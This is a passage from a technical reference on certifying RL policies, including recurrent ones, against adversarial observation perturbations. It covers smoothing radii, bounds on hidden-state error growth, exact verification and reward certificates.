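Since software checks alone may fail, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend hardening the channels through which observations arrive and adding defences in hardware and in the wider system. Memory can make a single protected channel much more useful. If one scale beside the turntable is known to be accurate, it will have weighed all five boxes after five steps, and an agent that remembers those readings can ignore the other four scales. Natural candidates for protection include the power network's rotor-angle sensor and a car's own wheel and motion sensors, which spoofed satellite signals do not affect.

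Reward can also serve as a protected channel, but researchers disagree about whether the agent can observe it. The agent in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* learns its true total reward after every episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent has no independent reward signal, and add that rewards are often too rare or too late to reveal an attack in time to prevent damage. Each assumption is reasonable for some tasks. A trading program can check its account balance, but a car may get no clear signal until it crashes.

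The agent's record of its own actions doesn't pass through the attacked channel, and the agent can use its actions to test its sensors. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) lists work on one such method, physical watermarking, in which a controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings respond to it. If an attacker plays back recorded readings, they will not respond correctly. The strongest illusory attacks would pass this test, because they compute each false observation from the action the agent has just taken.

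Detecting an attack also helps only if the agent has something safe to do next, and Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. A car can slow down and stop when its position readings seem wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying with whatever readings it has.

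## What can be guaranteed for a policy with memory

To prove anything about a trained recurrent policy under attack, one has to track the attack's effects through the policy's hidden state. A memoryless policy is easier to analyze because one can check each state separately.

### Certificates for a single step

The simplest certificate for a memoryless policy is a proof that, in a given true state s, the policy takes the same action for every observation in B(s). If actions are continuous, the proof instead bounds how much the action can change.

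One way to obtain such a proof is to add random noise to the observation many times, record the action the policy picks each time, and take the most frequent one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the policy picks the winning action with probability p (above one half), no false observation closer to the true one than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 90% becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the action is safe against any shift of up to 0.128, measured as ordinary straight-line distance.

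*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) computes this radius for simulated robots that cross a shared grid. The certificate holds only for the policy that takes the vote, but the deployed robots act on a single observation without added noise. Fine-tuning the robots to increase the radius still raised their success rate from 59.2% to 77.5% under the worst attack tried.

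Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give a similar formula for policies that estimate the value of each action and pick the highest. They average each estimate over the noise and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the results for the best two actions, the safe radius is

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

More noise increases σ but also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so too much of it shrinks the radius.

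For a memoryless policy in a deterministic environment, these single-step proofs together prove that an attack can't change the agent's actions in the whole episode. If the first action stays the same, so does the second true state. The certificate for that state then guarantees that the second action stays the same, and so on to the end. The agent therefore earns the same reward as it would have without an attack. In a random environment, every state the agent might reach needs its own certificate. If the actions change slightly, Theorem 5 still limits the loss.

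### Why the steps do not add up for a recurrent policy

Suppose a car tracks its heading by adding up readings of how far it has turned, and corrects its steering when the total exceeds 0.35 degrees. The car is driving straight, so every true reading is 0. The adversary can shift each reading by 0.1 degrees.

If the stored total is correct, one false reading raises it to 0.1 at most, and the car doesn't steer. This can be proved for every step of the drive, but each proof assumes that the total is correct when the step begins. After the first false reading, the total is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Four false readings in a row raise the total to 0.4, and the car steers off its straight course.

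The same thing can happen in any recurrent policy. After the first false observation, the hidden state could be anywhere in a set, which Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define by a recursion. In the notation used here,

H(t) = { f(h, ô) : h in H(t−1), ô in B(s(t)) }

where H(0) contains only the known initial hidden state. A valid certificate for step t has to cover every hidden state in H(t−1) combined with every observation in B(s(t)).

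### How fast the set can grow

A simple way to bound the set is to track its radius r(t), the greatest possible distance between the attacked hidden state and the clean one. Let e be the limit on each perturbation. Let L_h be a number such that one update never multiplies a difference between two hidden states by more than L_h, and let L_o be the corresponding number for differences between observations. Then

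r(t+1) = L_h r(t) + L_o e

The first term carries the old error forward, and the second adds the error from the new false observation. L_h and L_o hold for all hidden states and observations, so the bound is valid even for large errors, whereas the product of Jacobians approximates the effect of a small error along one run.

Starting from r(0) = 0, the solution is

r(t) = L_o e · (L_h^t − 1) / (L_h − 1)

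or t · L_o e if L_h is exactly 1. The table shows this reference's own arithmetic for L_o = 0.1, in multiples of e.

| L_h | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | just under 1 | stays below 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | grows steadily |
| 1.05 | 1.26 | 20.9 | 261 | grows exponentially |

With L_h = 0.9, the error stays below e however long the episode lasts, so one can certify each step by showing that the action is the same for all hidden states within e of the clean one. With L_h = 1.05, the bound soon becomes useless. For example, if e is 0.01 and every number in the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, a bound of 261 e is 2.61, which is larger than the maximum possible difference of 2 between two such numbers.

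The recursion also assumes that the true observations are the same with and without the attack. This holds only until the attack changes an action. The car's position then changes too, and the bound has to include the error in its true state.

### Loose bounds and fragile policies

The bound of 261 e may be larger than any shift an attack can cause in the hidden state. L_h describes the worst single update, and that worst case may not occur at every step or point in the same direction each time.

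The gap between the bound and the true error can be very large, as in the earlier example of a two-number hidden state where errors grow before they fade. At each step both numbers halve, and the first also gains ten times the second's previous value. If we measure the error by whichever number is further off, L_h is 10.5. The bound then allows an initial error of 1 to grow to about 16 billion in ten steps, while the true error by then is at most 0.2.

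A better measure of distance fixes most of this problem. If an error in the second number counts 40 times as much as one in the first, L_h falls to 0.75 and the bound after ten steps is about 2.3, even though the memory itself is unchanged.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give another example, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

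y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU( y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1) )

The memory z starts at 0 and stays there. For y₁ to equal 1, x₂ must equal 1, and then y₂ is at least 1 as well. Interval propagation, a common method, loses this connection because it calculates the range of each number separately. Its ranges allow y₁ to be as high as 1 while y₂ is as low as 0, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps.

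Marzari and Marchesini describe the same problem in recurrent policies. Bounding each number in the hidden state with its own interval allows combinations that no history could produce. A proof may then fail because of a hidden state that the agent can never reach.

A proof can also fail because of the limits of the software. Hosseini and colleagues tried to prove that a policy with 32 recurrent units keeps a pole within a given angle of upright forever. They report that the program found a proof for the strictest of four limits, π/40, in 41 seconds. A pole that stays within π/40 also stays within any wider angle, yet the program ran out of time on two of the three wider limits.

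Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxations to compute such bounds for their memoryless SA-PPO agents. A convex relaxation encloses all the outputs a network could produce in a simpler shape, which gives a true upper limit on how much the action can change. In the ATLA experiments, they found that convex relaxations of LSTMs took a lot of computation, so they looked for the most harmful observation with two steps of a noisy gradient search instead. This search can help train a smoother policy, but it may miss the worst observation, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the action can change.

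### Checking every possible path

Exact methods avoid loose bounds by considering every path the agent and its environment could take. The first approach for recurrent agents, which Akintunde and colleagues published in 2019, unrolls the network. Ten steps of a recurrent network become one large feedforward network with ten copies of the same layers, which existing tools can check. The unrolled network grows with every step, and the time needed to check it grows much faster.

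Hosseini and colleagues encode the steps directly as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit needs a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. A policy with 64 recurrent units has up to 640 of these variables over ten steps, and each one can double the number of cases. To reduce the number of variables, the method first runs interval propagation, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off.

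They tested such a policy, with two layers of 32 units, on a simulated moon lander in random wind. The table gives the time in seconds needed to determine whether the lander's tilt is always below 6 degrees (π/30) at a given step. The middle column gives times for an earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023).

| Step | Unrolled network (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Direct encoding with intervals (2025) |
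|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Ten steps is short for a control task. Proving that an agent is safe for an unlimited time requires an invariant, which is a set of pairs of true state and hidden state that contains every possible starting pair and that the system never leaves. If every pair in the set is safe, the agent is always safe. Hosseini and colleagues found invariants in about 5 to 12 seconds for a pole-balancing policy with two layers of 16 units. But they also proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

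The guarantees apply to a simplified simulator in which straight-line pieces replace the trigonometric functions. The policies in these tests were simple recurrent networks. An LSTM's gates follow smooth curves, which would also have to be replaced with straight-line pieces.

Hosseini and colleagues did not include an observation adversary, but their framework seems able to accommodate one. Their model allows several possible next states at each step, and the proof must hold for all of them. The model could also allow any offset within ε to be added to the observation at each step. The proof would then cover every sequence of offsets, including those chosen by an adversary that adapts and knows the hidden state. Each step would add more possibilities to check, so the times in the table would probably rise.

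Another approach is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to check. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a simpler policy from a recurrent network and verify it in a known POMDP. If the check fails, they use the result to improve either the extracted policy or the network. An adversary that follows a known, fixed rule amounts to sensor noise, so this kind of guarantee could cover it, but not an adversary that adapts. Marzari and Marchesini add that the extraction divides the hidden state into discrete cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the hidden state.

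### Estimating how often a policy fails

Marzari and Marchesini estimate what share of the possible hidden states would make a policy act badly, rather than giving exact proofs. They show that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The RNN-ProVe method records which hidden states occur in which true states during training, and uses these records to train a classifier that recognizes hidden states the policy could really have. It then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead to a forbidden action. About 10,400 accepted samples are enough to keep the sampling error below 2 percentage points with 99.95% confidence.

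The policies used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles.

| Grid | GRU units | Slower exact calculation | RNN-ProVe | Random hidden states, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% | 1.42% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 13.37% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% | 4.94% |

The exact calculation used the same classifier and took about 18 minutes on the middle grid, while RNN-ProVe took 0.02 seconds once the classifier was trained. Without the classifier, most of the apparent failures on the smallest grid came from hidden states the agent would never reach. The largest policies tested had 32 units and controlled pairs of agents pushing a box together.

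These percentages are not guarantees against an adversary. An adversary would try to steer the agent into the 0.79% of hidden states that lead to a collision. False observations might also produce hidden states that never occurred in training, which the classifier would probably reject as impossible. One could attack the agent while collecting the records, but the estimate would then depend on the attacks used.

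### Guarantees on total reward

The certificate by Kumar and colleagues avoids the hidden state altogether. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation after the adversary has altered it, and then acts as usual. Suppose that without an attack the noisy agent reaches some total reward with probability p. If the combined size of all perturbations in the episode is at most B, the probability under attack is at least

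Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. With p = 95%, the guarantee is 74% if B equals σ, and 36% if B is twice σ.

The proof does not restrict the agent's memory. Kumar and colleagues treat the agent and environment as one system whose next output may depend on everything that came before, so the agent could be an LSTM of any size. The guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary, even one that knows the hidden state. It assumes that the adversary cannot see the new noise before choosing its perturbation and cannot write to the agent's memory directly.

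The guarantee still holds for a policy with memory because the hidden state is calculated from the noisy observations. An attack that barely changes the probability of each series of noisy observations also barely changes the probability of any result calculated from them. The proof shows that no adversary can do more damage than one that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the guarantee is exact, so improving the formula would require further assumptions about the agent or the environment.

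The main drawback is that B limits the combined size of the changes over the whole episode. If the adversary can instead make a change of size ε at each of T steps, the combined size is ε√T. For Hopper, with 11 numbers per observation and 1,000 steps, the combined size can reach about 105 (√11,000) times the limit on each number. To keep even the 74% guarantee, the agent would need noise 105 times as large as that limit, which would probably obscure its readings.

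Kumar and colleagues therefore certified short tasks, such as a single round of Pong (about 100 steps). They estimated the reward from 10,000 noisy episodes, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under an actual attack. But the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. The protected agents also earned much more under attack than the guaranteed reward, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

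Their agents had no hidden state and used a few recent frames at most. A recurrent agent might get a stronger certificate, because the guarantee depends on the agent only through p, and an agent that averages several noisy readings should lose less reward to the noise the defence adds. The bound would already cover any harm that memory does under attack.

Wu, Li and colleagues offer two further kinds of reward certificate, both for policies that act on the current observation. One covers percentiles of the reward. If each of H perturbations has size at most ε, the reward that the attacked agent exceeds half the time is at least as high as a lower percentile of its reward without an attack, namely

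Φ( −ε√H / σ )

With ε a tenth of σ and 100 steps, this is the 16th percentile. With 400 steps, it is the 2nd.

Their result holds for adaptive adversaries and recurrent policies, but their proof does not establish this. It treats the perturbations as one fixed list, whereas an adaptive adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing how the agent reacted to earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard smoothing proofs fail for this reason. Applying Kumar and colleagues' theorem with B = ε√H gives the same percentile and covers both cases.

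The other certificate uses a search tree. In a deterministic environment, the search works out which actions the adversary could cause in the current state, follows each one to the next state, and repeats. The lowest reward at the end of any branch is a guaranteed minimum. In the Atari game Freeway, this minimum often equalled the reward under an actual attack, so in those cases it could not have been higher. In Pong, it was above zero only for small perturbations.

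The search would be much harder with a recurrent policy. Each branch would have to carry a set of possible hidden states, and a larger set usually allows more actions. Wu, Li and colleagues also save time by reusing results when the search returns to a state it has already explored. With memory, the agent may return to the same environment state with a different hidden state, so the old result may not apply.

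*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the work of Kumar and colleagues and calculates a lower bound on the average reward directly by optimization. Its smoothed policy again depends only on the current state.

The table compares what each method covers.

| Method | What it guarantees | Policies with memory? | Adaptive observation adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
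| Single-step radius (Ahmed; Wu, Li and colleagues) | same action in one state | no | yes |
| Tree search (Wu, Li and colleagues) | minimum reward, deterministic environments | no | yes |
| Noise on every observation (Kumar and colleagues) | average reward, limited total perturbation | yes, any size | yes |
| Exact verification (Hosseini and colleagues) | a stated property on every path | yes, tested up to 64 units | not included |
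| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | estimated share of bad hidden states | yes, tested up to 32 units | no |

### The price of a shorter memory

A designer can also make a policy easier to certify by limiting what it remembers. The rest of this section is this reference's own reasoning and arithmetic.

One option is to replace the hidden state with a window of the last k observations, as Atari agents do with four frames. The policy is then a feedforward network with k times as many inputs. Single-step certificates work again if they cover k false observations at once. If the attack changes each observation by at most ε, the combined change can reach ε√k, so a window of 25 observations needs a safe radius five times as large as a single observation does.

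The agent loses any information older than its window. If it passes a sign 50 steps before a junction and has a window of 25, it must guess at the junction, even when nobody attacks. It could keep a longer record of its own actions, which was all it needed in the three-state example. However, a false observation can cause a wrong action, and an accurate record of that action may still influence later decisions.

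Another option is to reset the hidden state at regular intervals. With L_h = 1.05 and L_o = 0.1, a reset every 20 steps keeps the error below 3.4 e, compared with 261 e after 100 steps without resets. But just after a reset, the agent has nothing to compare a new observation with, and an adversary that knows the schedule can attack then.

A third option is to build the network so that L_h stays below 1, which makes old errors fade by at least a fixed factor at each step. In an LSTM, the whole update has to shrink differences, so limiting the forget gate alone is not enough.

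Such a network forgets true observations as fast as false ones. With L_h = 0.9, any difference between two hidden states shrinks to at most 0.5% of its size after 50 steps, including the difference between having seen a sign for left and one for right. The majority vote over five signs, ten steps apart, needed a memory that keeps about 98.4% of its value per step, so a network with L_h = 0.9 cannot hold that vote. Raising L_h to 0.984 would allow it, but with L_o still at 0.1, the limit on the error would rise from e to 6.25 e.
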